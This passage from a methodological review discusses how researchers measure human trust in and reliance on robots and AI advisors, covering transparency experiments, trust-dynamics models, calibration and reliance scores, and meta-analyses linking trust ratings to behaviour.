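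The groups also differed before they started. On the Schaefer scale, the group with zones scored 9.6 points higher than the status-only group after seeing just a picture of the robot, and 13.7 points higher at the end, so about 70% of the final difference was there from the beginning. The third survey had no earlier score for comparison, so some of the difference on that survey may also have been there from the beginning.

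The scores are also weak evidence about the effect of showing projections. When the researchers asked which parts of the display had been useful, 12 of the 15 students with the fullest display named the current status icon, and nobody named the projected status or the uncertain zones. Boyce and colleagues consider their study better suited as a pilot. In a later experiment with the robot, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen did find a significant effect of transparency on trust (*Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, 2017).

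### After the robot makes an error

Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020), in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, varied the robot's reliability and transparency at two levels each, and every participant experienced all four combinations. Participants watched a squad of soldiers and a robot cross a training course while also looking out for targets. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), the soldiers always responded correctly to events on the course, but the robot sometimes misunderstood the situation and did the wrong thing.

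Participants who had seen an error rated the robot's reliability lower, even when it made no further errors. These ratings recovered slowly. Participants' confidence in their own ratings stayed low for the rest of the trials, and they reported less trust in the robot. Neither transparency nor reliability affected target detection, workload or awareness of the situation.

Wright and colleagues call the effect of errors profound and lasting, but even someone who simply kept count would recover slowly. After nine successes and one failure, the robot's record is 90%. Ten more successes bring it to 95%, and another twenty to 97.5%, so an accurate observer would still rate it below a robot with a perfect record. An error can also reasonably make people less confident in their estimate of the robot's reliability. For a person who starts with no opinion and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard deviation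 around that estimate is about 4 percentage points after 20 successes in 20 attempts, and about 6 after 19 in 20. To show that people overreacted, a researcher would have to compare the drop in their trust with the drop that the robot's record justified.

It is also somewhat unclear which participants were compared. The Army's account contrasts participants who saw an error with participants who never did, but in a design where each participant experiences all four conditions, all of them should eventually encounter the unreliable robot. If errors have lasting effects, they may also lower the ratings of a reliable robot that comes next. Varying the order of conditions between participants spreads this carry-over across conditions but doesn't remove it.

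Wright and colleagues suggest that reliability may influence people's perceptions of a robot more than transparency does. This comparison depends on how much the experiment varied each one. Even in the less transparent condition, the robot explained its actions, its reasons and the outcome it expected. The more transparent condition added only the underlying logic. A comparison with a robot that explained nothing might have shown a larger effect of transparency.

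Greater transparency raised trust in one function, the robot's collecting and filtering of information. In the first IMPACT experiment, transparency raised trust in the agent's decisions but not in its analysis. A result for a single function needs to be replicated, however, because four independent tests at the usual .05 threshold have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive.

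### What people can show by watching

Having participants watch instead of decide prevents their choices from affecting what they learn about the agent. Everyone who watches the same recording of a robot is shown the same errors, though they may not notice them all. In the convoy task, people who accepted wrong suggestions may have thought better of the agent because they never noticed its errors.

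But the ratings don't measure whether people would override the robot, or whether they would do so when it was wrong. A display that lowered trust after an error might lead operators to catch the next one, or to reject good actions along with bad ones. Lee and See's definition of trust also refers to situations of vulnerability, but the participants had little to lose if the robot failed. People might rate a robot differently if its mistakes could hurt them.

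Researchers can still record some behaviour in these studies, such as how often participants look at the robot. In one of the four experiments in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. Participants in the squad experiment did not miss more targets with the unreliable robot. This may mean that they did not watch it much more closely, or that they had enough attention to do both.

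### From one rating to a trust curve

A questionnaire given only at the end of a session doesn't measure how trust changed during it. A participant whose trust rose from 40 to 70 would get the same score as one whose trust fell from 100 to 70.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* describes a 1992 experiment in which Lee and Moray asked participants to rate their trust on a 10-point scale after every trial. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and a pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose gradually while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

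Lee and Moray modelled trust on each trial as depending on trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault occurred. In simplified form,

$$T_t = \varphi\,T_{t-1} + a\,P_t - b\,F_t,$$

where *P* is performance, *F* is 1 if there is a fault and 0 otherwise, and *φ* is the share of trust that carries over. If *φ* is 0.7 and a fault costs 20 points on a 100-point scale, trust is 20 points lower on that trial, 14 points lower on the next and about 10 on the one after. Ten trials later, the difference is about half a point. A final questionnaire would therefore miss an early fault almost completely.

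*Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) varied when the robot's reliability dropped during a run, which affected both trust and when people switched the robot's autonomy mode. *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) measured trust during the run. Early drops in reliability reduced trust, but ratings taken after the run masked the loss. Trust also showed inertia, meaning it was slow to change. Feedback about the robot's confidence changed how people divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of trust, so even a complete record of trust would not have shown that effect.

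Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, looked for a single number to represent the whole session. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe the task. Participants steered four simulated drones with a joystick and searched the drones' images for threats. Each task had its own display, and participants could see only one at a time. A threat detector that was 70, 80 or 90% reliable warned them of danger. They rated their trust, the detector's reliability and their own confidence after each of 100 trials, in a session that took about an hour.

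Plotting the trust ratings against the trial number gives a curve. Since the trials are evenly spaced, the area under it divided by the number of trials is essentially the average rating:

$$\bar T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} T_i.$$

Yang and colleagues concluded that this average captures what they call "trust of entirety" better than a questionnaire at the end does. That is partly true by definition, because they define the term as trust across the person's whole experience with the automation. The average also doesn't show whether trust rose or fell. Ratings that rise steadily from 40 to 80 have the same average, 60, as ratings that fall steadily from 80 to 40, so researchers should publish the curve too.

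Averaging across people can hide just as much, because an average curve could suggest that everyone trusts a detector moderately when some people trust it a good deal and others not at all. Guo and Yang analysed the 39 participants whose detector gave only binary alerts. Most people's trust responded to the detector's performance and then settled down, but some people's kept fluctuating, and four participants reported almost no trust throughout. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) also found three types of trust curve among 130 people.

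Rating trust after every trial interrupts the task, but researchers may not need that many ratings. Guo and Yang collected a rating on each of the first 10 trials and then predicted the rest from a detector's successes and failures. Their predictions were off by about 6 points on a 100-point scale when they used a further rating every 2 trials, about 7 points with one every 10 trials, and 8.5 points with one every 25.

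### Offset, gap and tracking

A trust curve becomes evidence about calibration only when a researcher compares it with the agent's reliability. If $T_t$ is a person's rating in block *t* of a session and $R_t$ is the agent's true reliability in that block, two simple scores are

$$\text{offset} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(T_t - R_t), \qquad \text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|T_t - R_t|.$$

The offset shows whether the person trusts too much or too little on average. The gap shows how far the ratings are from the true values in either direction. Tracking is how closely one person's ratings rise and fall with reliability. Researchers can measure it with the correlation between *T* and *R* across that person's blocks.

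Suppose the agent's reliability over five blocks is 90, 90, 60, 60 and 90%. The table gives scores for four hypothetical participants. The slope is the average change in the trust rating, in points, for each percentage point change in reliability.

| Ratings | Offset | Gap | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80, 50, 50, 80 | −10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 78, 78, 78, 78, 78 | 0 | 14.4 | none | 0 |
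| 79, 79, 78, 78, 79 | +0.6 | 13.8 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 90, 90, 90, 60, 60 | 0 | 12 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The person who always answers 78 has an offset of zero, because 78 is the agent's average reliability, but their ratings don't respond to its decline. The person who answers 80 and then 50 is always 10 points too low, but their ratings follow every change. A researcher who reported only the offset would rank the first person above the second, which is wrong for most purposes.

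Correlation has two weaknesses. It is undefined for someone whose ratings never change, and leaving such people out would remove the clearest cases of poor tracking. It is also perfect for someone whose rating drops from 79 to 78 when reliability falls by 30 points, which Lee and See would call poor resolution. The slope of ratings on reliability avoids both problems because it is zero in the first case and close to zero in the second.

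The last person in the table notices every change one block late and gets a correlation of only 0.17. Desai and colleagues found that trust changes slowly, so real participants will often show the same pattern. Some delay is also unavoidable. When reliability falls to 60%, there is still a 22% chance that the next three trials will all succeed, and nobody could detect the change from those. Comparing ratings with the agent's recent record, or with reliability a few trials earlier, would distinguish a slow response from no response.

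If the agent's reliability never changes, researchers can't measure tracking or resolution, and the offset isn't very informative. When two displays show the same agent, subtracting one offset from the other cancels out the agent's reliability and leaves only the difference in average trust.

### A trust rating is not a probability

The offset and the gap both treat a trust rating of 80 as equivalent to a reliability of 80%, but neither a mark on a line nor a score on the Jian questionnaire is a percentage of correct answers. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, the line ran from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely". A person could sensibly put little trust in an agent that is right 90% of the time if its errors were deadly.

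The same study shows that measured trust depends heavily on the instrument. After the last trial, participants also filled in adapted versions of the Jian questionnaire and an older questionnaire by Muir and Moray.

| Agent's reliability | Last rating on the line | Jian | Muir and Moray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

Read as percentages, these scores would mean that people undertrusted the 80% reliable agent by 6 points according to the line and by 26 according to the Jian questionnaire. Subtracting a constant wouldn't reconcile the two, because they differ by 6 points at 70% reliability and by 20 at 80%. All three scores rise with reliability, so comparing the direction of change is safer than comparing distances from the diagonal.

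Changes in trust depend on the person's own answers as well as the agent's reliability. Participants in this study first gave their own answer, then saw the agent's recommendation and answered again. When their first answer was right and the agent was wrong, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they finished with the wrong answer and by 3.7 if they finished with the right one (*p* = .01). Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it led them to correct a wrong first answer and by 1.2 when their first answer was already right (*p* < .001). Two people using the same agent can therefore end up with different levels of trust because one is better at the task.

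Wrong recommendations also changed trust more than correct ones. Guo and Yang built this into a model in which each success adds weight $w_s$ in favour of trusting the agent and each failure adds weight $w_f$ against. After many trials with an agent of reliability *r*, trust settles at

$$\frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s + (1-r)\,w_f}.$$

If successes and failures have equal weight, trust settles at the agent's reliability, *r*. If failures count twice as much as successes, trust settles at 82% for an agent that is right 90% of the time, and at 54% for one that is right 70% of the time. More experience would not close this gap between trust and reliability. The gap could be a bias, or the person may consider failures more serious than successes are valuable, in which case it isn't an error.

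Asking people how reliable they think the agent is avoids much of this trouble, since perceived and true reliability are both percentages. Yang's participants rated trust and perceived reliability separately, so a researcher can check whether a person who trusts the detector too little has also misjudged its accuracy. As with the combat identification aid, though, researchers have to specify which kind of reliability they are asking about. When threats are rare, a detector can classify 90% of all images correctly even though half of its alerts are false.

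*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes measuring trust, reliance and system capability in comparable units, using ratio scales, which have a true zero and equal units. The paper uses a game in which a person cooperates with a robot. A true zero makes it meaningful to say that one amount is twice another, but it doesn't establish how much trust a given level of capability deserves.

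### Whether calibrated people perform better

Researchers want calibrated trust mainly because they expect it to improve decisions. *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?* (Merritt, Lee and colleagues, 2015) tested this with students who screened X-ray images with an automated aid. The study scored how accurately students perceived the aid's reliability at one point in time, how closely their perceptions followed changes in its reliability, and how closely their trust followed those changes. Only the accuracy score was significantly associated with performance. Together, the three scores accounted for 9% of the variation in performance and 4% in how well students detected the aid's failures.

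Even this association may not mean that calibration improves performance. Students who were good at reading X-rays could spot more of the aid's mistakes, so they would have had a better idea of its reliability.

A weak association is also to be expected in many tasks, because people can know how often an aid is right without knowing which of its answers are wrong. Knowing how often it is right helps mainly when people must decide whether to hand over the task, and then only if the aid is sometimes better than they are and sometimes worse. Suppose people use the agent whose reliability was 90, 90, 60, 60 and 90% only in blocks where they rate it above their own accuracy. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone and rates the agent at 80, 80, 50, 50 and 80 will take over in the two 60% blocks and be right 82% of the time overall. If the same person rated the agent at 78 in every block, they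 would always use it and be right 78% of the time.

The constant rating does better for a person who is right only 55% of the time when working alone. The agent is better than this person in every block, so the constant rating again gives 78% accuracy. The other ratings track changes in reliability perfectly but are 10 points too low, so the person takes over when the agent is 60% reliable, and accuracy falls to 76%.

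## Scores of appropriate reliance from first and final answers

Agreement rates include plans that operators would have chosen without the advice, and most transparency experiments don't record what operators would have chosen on their own. Researchers can find out by asking operators for an answer before the advice and again after it.

### The judge-advisor design

This method comes from research on how people take advice from one another. Psychologists call the decision-maker the "judge" and the source of the advice the "advisor". The judge answers alone, sees the advice, and then answers again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used the two answers to define two scores in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*.

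Both scores count only the cases in which the advice differs from the first answer. If there are only two possible answers, one side must be right in each of these disagreements:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switches to right advice after a wrong first answer}}{\text{all wrong first answers that met right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

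Suppose a person decides 100 cases this way.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Second answer | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | Kept in all | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switched in 18 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | Kept in 12 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Kept in all | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 18/30, or .60, and relative self-reliance is 12/15, or .80. The person would have been right 65 times alone and was right 80 times with advice. But the agent was also right 80 times, so always copying it would have produced just as many right answers.

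This person accepted 68 of the 80 right recommendations and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. The person's first answer already matched the recommendation in 50 of those 68 cases and 5 of those 8, but a table of acceptances and rejections would not distinguish these cases from the rest.

Compared with copying the agent, this person gains the 12 cases in which they rightly kept their own answer and loses the 12 in which they wrongly did so. In general, if only the agent is right in *C* cases and only the person is right in *I* cases, the person beats the agent when

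$$\text{relative self-reliance} \times I > (1 - \text{relative AI reliance}) \times C.$$

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person with advice outperforms both the person alone and the agent alone. The person in the example just misses that standard. If *C* were 15 and *I* were 30, a person with the same two scores would get 83 answers right, compared with 80 alone and 65 for the agent. The scores therefore can't show whether the advice was worth having unless researchers also report the number of cases of each kind.

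### Explanations of advice about hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues tested the scores on 199 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave a first answer, saw advice from a text classifier, and then gave a final answer. Half of the participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the classifier. The classifier was right on 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers chose the test reviews so that it was right on only half of them.

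| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| First answers right | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Final answers right | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The explanations raised relative AI reliance (*p* = .05), while relative self-reliance did not differ reliably (*p* = .54). The test of self-reliance was too imprecise to rule out that people simply became more willing to follow the agent, although Schemmer and colleagues argue that relative self-reliance would then have fallen significantly too. Judging from the published statistics, the true change in relative self-reliance could plausibly be anything from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 5. That range includes the fall of about 9 points that a general increase in switching would have caused.

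Like the two rates in the IMPACT experiments, these scores add up to about 1 if people can't tell right advice from wrong. The sum was 1.01 for the group without explanations, which switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. The group's high self-reliance therefore reflected a general reluctance to switch, though Schemmer and colleagues took it as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With explanations, the sum was only slightly better, at 1.08.

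Later experiments also give little reason to think that explanations help people catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, while people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The researchers found no reliable difference between right and wrong advice in how explanations affected whether people followed it (*p* = .387). They warn against concluding that explanations helped people distinguish the two, even though the pattern looks like the one in the hotel study. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), which compared decisions before and after advice, found no positive effect of explanations on any form of reliance.

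Each person's scores in the hotel study are also based on only about four opportunities of each kind, and a participant with no opportunities of one kind has no score.

### When a low score is not a mistake

Participants in the hotel study who saw only advice would have done slightly better if they had never switched, since 55.5% of their first answers were correct, compared with 53.9% of their final ones. Someone who never switched would still get the lowest possible score for relative AI reliance, because the score treats every rejection of correct advice as a failure, even if the person had no reason to believe the agent.

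The usual case-by-case definition of appropriate reliance has the same problem. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) discusses that definition and proposes judging the strategy instead of the outcome. On that view, a person relies appropriately by following their own judgment or the system's, whichever is more likely to be right, even if the choice turns out badly.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* turns this idea into a calculation. It starts from the reliance level *γ*, the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the agent's answer, and compares four levels of performance:

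- $R_0$ is the better of two fixed policies, always following the agent or always keeping the first answer.
- $R$ is the best anyone could expect to do by choosing between the two answers with all the available information.
- $R_m$ is the best anyone could do with that information while following the agent exactly as often as the person did.
- $B$ is what the person achieved.

The shortfall from $R$ then splits into two parts:

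$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{R - R_0}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - B}{R - R_0}.$$

Reliance loss comes from following the agent too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions. This split resembles the one between *c* and *d′*, except that both parts are losses in performance.

To apply this to the 100 cases, we have to specify what the person could have known. Suppose the display shows whether the agent has read the commander's latest message. The agent has read it in 30 of the 45 disagreements and is right in 27 of those. It is right in only 3 of the other 15. The ideal policy is to follow the agent when it has read the message and keep one's own answer when it hasn't. This gives 39 right answers in the disagreements and 89 overall, so $R$ is 89. Always following the agent gives 80 right answers overall,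 so $R_0$ is 80.

The ideal decision-maker adopts the agent's answer in 67% of disagreements. The person in the example did so in 21 of 45, or 47%. Someone who made all 21 switches in the first group could expect 81.8 right answers overall, which is $R_m$. The reliance loss is (89 − 81.8)/9, or .80, and the discrimination loss is (81.8 − 80)/9, or .20, so most of this person's loss comes from following the agent too rarely.

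The calculation also shows that an ideal decision-maker, who makes the best use of the display, should have a relative AI reliance of .90 and a relative self-reliance of .80. The person in the example matches the second score and falls short only on the first, which means the person relied on the agent too little. Without this comparison, a researcher might mistake the three cases in which the person gave up a right answer for overreliance.

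Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments this way. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with an agent about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve performance, and Bansal's team suspected that they had made people rely on the agent too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues found that people did follow the agent more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance far more. Telling people to trust the agent less would therefore have helped little, and they needed information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

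In another, Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the agent was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the participants' first answers. The experiment could hardly have shown people and the agent together outperforming the agent alone, whichever display it used.

The weak point is estimating $R$, because almost every review or exam question is unique and the data can't show how often the agent is right on similar cases. The main reanalysis treated each outcome as if it were fully predictable from the case. In the example, that would raise $R$ from 89 to 95, $R_m$ from 81.8 to 86, and discrimination loss from .20 to .40, even though the person's behavior hadn't changed. Guo's team repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped, which avoids this exaggeration, and reached the same conclusions.

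### Three figures for overreliance

Raees and Papangelis found little agreement on which scores to use. They searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and kept 22 of 729 search results. Ten of the 22 used what they call the traditional view, which compares only the advice with the final decision. Ten used Schemmer's view. The other two used a "dominance" view, proposed by Cabitza and colleagues, which also includes cases where the advice and first answer match, and measures whether the agent's influence did good or harm.

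The choice greatly affects the results. Here are three ways to calculate overreliance for the person with 100 cases. The last is the formula that Raees and Papangelis give in their own list of measures.

| What counts as overreliance | Cases | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong final answer that matches wrong advice | 8 | 20 pieces of wrong advice | 40% |
| Giving up a right first answer for wrong advice | 3 | 15 right first answers that met wrong advice | 20% |
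| Giving up a right first answer for wrong advice | 3 | 45 disagreements | 7% |

The first figure includes five mistakes that the person would have made without the agent. The third depends on how often the agent is right, because a more accurate agent adds disagreements in which its advice is correct and can't mislead anyone. Figures for "overreliance" can therefore be compared across papers only if the papers used the same denominator.

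Twenty of the 22 studies collected a first answer before showing advice, and four showed the advice immediately; some used both designs. Twenty also used novices, mostly paid online workers, and about half of the studies acknowledged this as a limitation. Novices are often barely better than chance, as in the hotel study, so they have little basis for deciding when to overrule an agent. A trained operator would disagree with the agent on different cases and might have better reasons.

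### Expert quiz players with two agents

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams, each with two AI agents that they had picked from a pool of 16. On some questions, the team first agreed on an answer without help, then saw both agents' answers, with confidence ratings and explanations, and gave a final answer.

The teams were right on 42.8% of first answers and 81.7% of final ones. Someone who always picked the better of the two agents' answers would have been right 77.6% of the time. Teams failed to adopt an available right answer after a wrong first answer in 3.9% of cases, and the agents misled them after a right first answer in 1.7% of cases.

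These rates are not comparable with those in the hotel study, although they look far better. The 1.7% is a share of 666 right first answers, and at least one agent had given the same answer in 604 of them. In the other 62, neither agent supported the team, and teams gave up their right answer 12.9% of the time. Their relative self-reliance in those cases was about .87, which is still high. The paper's formal definition of being misled requires at least one agent to be wrong, but these counts must include many cases in which both were right.

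The 3.9% is low partly because teams were unsure of their first answer in 820 of the 998 cases behind it. They missed the right answer in only 1.1% of those cases, compared with 16.9% of the cases where they were confident. A score for relative AI reliance can therefore be high because people are good at recognising their errors or because they were only guessing at first. Asking for a confidence rating with each first answer, as this study did, distinguishes the two explanations.

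The two-answer scheme can't describe a team that follows one agent by ignoring the other. In 31 cases, one agent repeated the team's wrong answer while the other gave the right one, and teams missed the right answer in 64.5% of these. The scheme also doesn't cover cases in which the team and both agents were wrong at first and the team then worked out the right answer. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because the 998 and 666 cases add up to more than the 1,440 responses the paper reports.

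### Does answering first change how people use advice?

Schemmer and colleagues raise the objection to their own design that someone who has already chosen an answer has thought about the problem and may not want to change their mind. They cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which answering first reduced overreliance. They suggest that their participants may have stuck to their first answers, which would help explain the low relative AI reliance in the hotel study.

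*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) compared the two procedures directly. Online workers read short descriptions of offenders and estimated how likely each was to be rearrested within three years. One group saw a statistical tool's estimate alongside the description. The other group gave an estimate first, then saw the tool's estimate and could revise their own.

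People who answered before seeing the tool's estimate gave final estimates significantly closer to it than people who saw it at once. The researchers had expected those who saw it at once to stay close to it. The two groups performed almost equally well, whereas Green and Chen had found in an earlier study of the same kind of task that people who answered first did better. Answering first can therefore make people follow advice less, as Buçinca's team found, or more, so researchers can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

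In Guo's third reanalysis, which used these data, the people who answered first came closer to relying on the tool the ideal amount but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. If that is typical, an experiment that collects first answers may underestimate how far people are from the ideal amount of reliance in ordinary use.

Counting switches can also miss much of the advice's effect. Fogliato's participants moved their probability estimates substantially towards the tool's, but rarely changed their yes-or-no prediction to match it. A person whose estimate rises from 20% to 45% has used the advice, yet both scores would record no switch if the person still predicts that the offender won't be rearrested. The tool gave only a probability in this study, so people might switch more often after a plain "yes" or "no". Participants also spent a median of only 10 seconds on each case,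 so they may not have been very committed to their first answers.

The effect of answering first matters less when researchers only compare two displays, because both groups answer first. It could still distort the comparison if people who have already worked through a problem read an explanation differently from people who haven't. The two groups' scores also cover different kinds of cases if the fuller display gives people extra facts before their first answer, because those facts change which first answers are right.

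### First answers in time-pressed military tasks

The design fits some military simulations better than others. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, participants had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles, so the researchers could easily have collected a choice before showing the software's recommendation. In the convoy task, participants learned from the agent's suggestion that they had a route decision to make. To collect a first answer, the researchers would have had to stop the convoy and ask whether it should take a detour, which would have alerted participants to the hazard and left them less time to watch the camera feeds.

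Even in slower tasks, having operators answer twice defeats part of the agent's purpose, which is to save them from working out each plan. Workload ratings would cover both decisions, and the time spent on the second would no longer show how long people need to evaluate a new recommendation.

Schemmer and colleagues suggest predicting first answers with a model of how people decide without advice. A simpler approach, like the one in *Beyond AI advice*, is to compare the advised group with a separate group that does the same missions alone. If $U$ is the share of missions that the unaided group gets right and $A$ is the share that the advised group gets right, then in a task with two options

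$$\text{relative AI reliance} \approx \frac{A_r - U_r}{1 - U_r}, \qquad \text{relative self-reliance} \approx \frac{A_w}{U_w},$$

where *r* marks missions on which the advice is right and *w* those on which it is wrong. This assumes that the two groups are equally skilled and that nobody abandons an answer the agent shares. In the example, first answers are right in 50 of the 80 cases with right advice and final answers in 68, so the first formula gives (.85 − .625)/.375, or .60. For the 20 cases with wrong advice, the second gives .60/.75, or .80. Both match the scores from the paired answers.

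When people do well alone, a small error in their measured unaided accuracy can change the estimate a lot. Participants in the vehicle experiment chose correctly on 84% of practice missions without an agent, and on 91% of missions with right advice and the fuller display. That gives a relative AI reliance of .44. But they did only 20 practice missions each, and if their true unaided accuracy was 80% or 88%, the estimate would be .55 or .25. The fuller display also gave them information they didn't have in practice, so some of the improvement may not have come from following the recommendation.

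Researchers could also ask for first answers on a random quarter of missions. Those missions would supply the two scores, and the rest would show how people decide when they see the advice straight away. If people accept right recommendations about as often on both kinds of mission, and the same holds for wrong ones, asking first has probably had little effect on how they use the advice. The scores would be less precise, however. With 100 missions and an agent that is right 80% of the time, only about five of the 25 missions with a first answer would have wrong advice, and each participant's relative self-reliance would depend on the few of those where their first answer was right.

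## How well trust ratings predict reliance

A trust questionnaire takes much less effort than collecting first answers or recording checks. If people who report more trust in an agent also rely on it more, researchers could substitute one measure for the other, and some have. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) cites five papers that ignored the difference between trust and reliance, then collects published correlations to estimate how much it matters. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) is a journal article on the same question.

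### Do people who trust more rely more?

Patton searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of the main human factors conference for studies that measured trust by questionnaire and reliance by behaviour (agreeing with an agent or switching it on). Patton excluded studies that reported only accuracy. Ten papers supplied 25 correlations, which ranged from −.23 to .71 and averaged .15, though the dissertation's discussion gives .13. A correlation of .15 means that trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in reliance between people. Assuming normally distributed scores, the more trusting of two randomly chosen participants would also be the more reliant about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

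Patton and Wickens also found that the average correlation between trust and reliance across people was quite low, and concluded that people who trust automation more don't necessarily rely on it more.

The table below regroups the dissertation's correlations by behaviour. Compliance and reliance are Patton's labels and follow Meyer's distinction between alarms and silence.

| Behaviour | Correlations | Papers | Range | Simple average | Weighted by participants |
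|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 10 | 4 | −.22 to .45 | .13 | .16 |
| Reliance | 9 | 5 | .11 to .47 | .21 | .20 |
| Use (switching automation on) | 6 | 3 | −.23 to .71 | .07 | .04 |
| All | 25 | 10 | −.23 to .71 | .15 | .16 |

Patton calls the average correlation of .15 weighted, but it is the unweighted mean, so a sample of six people counts as much as one of 360. Weighting by number of participants raises the average only slightly, and the result then depends heavily on one paper, by Chien and colleagues, which supplies 1,080 of the 2,132 participants. Without that paper, the weighted average falls to .10. The total of 2,132 is also too high, because it counts people more than once when a paper reports several correlations for the same sample.

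The extreme values are mostly noise. The correlation of .71 comes from six people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −.24 to .97. The same paper, by Muir and Moray, also reports a correlation of −.16, again from six people.

Averaging can also hide a pattern. In a paper by Huegli and colleagues, three correlations between trust and compliance were all negative (−.03 to −.22), and three between trust and reliance were all positive (.13 to .20). Participants who trusted the device more were slightly more willing to accept the absence of an alarm but slightly less willing to follow its alarms. The average of all six correlations is close to zero.

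Unreported results may have pushed the average correlation up. Patton points out that one paper reported a significant correlation between trust and reliance but gave no figure for the non-significant correlation between trust and compliance. Many other papers measured both trust and behaviour but never reported how the two were related.

So .15 isn't a good estimate of any particular relationship, but no reasonable way of combining these studies would produce a correlation high enough for a trust score to replace a count of acceptances. Other studies report higher correlations. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, for example, found a correlation of .45 between trust and compliance, which still leaves about 80% of the variation in compliance unexplained.

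### Trust and where people look

Trust predicts monitoring somewhat better. Patton reports an average correlation of −.31 between trust and how much people looked at the automation, so people who trusted it more tended to watch it less. Two of the three correlations in that average come from the same paper and are each based on 35 people. They are −.25 for a general tendency to trust automation and −.27 for trust in the situation at hand, and neither would be significant in a sample that small. The third, −.41, comes from six people.

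A fourth correlation had the opposite sign. In a study by Pak and colleagues, participants could ask for more information before accepting or rejecting the agent's suggestion, and those who trusted the agent more asked more often (.35). Patton left this result out of the −.31 because clicking for information and making sense of it takes more effort than a glance. That is a fair reason, but it means that the −.31 can't be applied to the kind of verification that the Berlin and Australian researchers recorded.

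*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments that separately measured trust based on performance (how well the automation works), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). People who reported more performance-based trust looked at the automated monitoring task less often. Trust based on process or purpose showed no such relationship. A single trust score that mixed the three would therefore probably be a worse predictor of looking than the performance items alone.

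In a later experiment, reported in *Automation to Autonomy*, Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025) followed 75 people over three sessions with an aid that was right 70% of the time. Performance-based trust rose and people looked less. But the two could be related over time only because both change with practice, and people may have looked less because they became bored or learned where to look. In *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed an earlier experiment by Sato's team, measuring how unpredictably people's eyes moved between parts of the display. People with more performance-based trust had more random eye movements. Because the reanalysis used existing data, it adds a new measure but does not independently confirm the earlier findings.

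Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust, but two studies in the same dissertation show how it could mislead. In one, people looked at the automated task less when their other work became harder, although their trust didn't change. In the other, they looked at it less and also trusted it less. A researcher who took less looking as a sign of more trust would have wrongly reported a rise in trust in both studies. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of trust measures, adds that glances are informative only when trust matters to what the person is doing, and that attempts to infer trust from patterns of eye movement have had inconsistent results.

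### Three relationships with different answers

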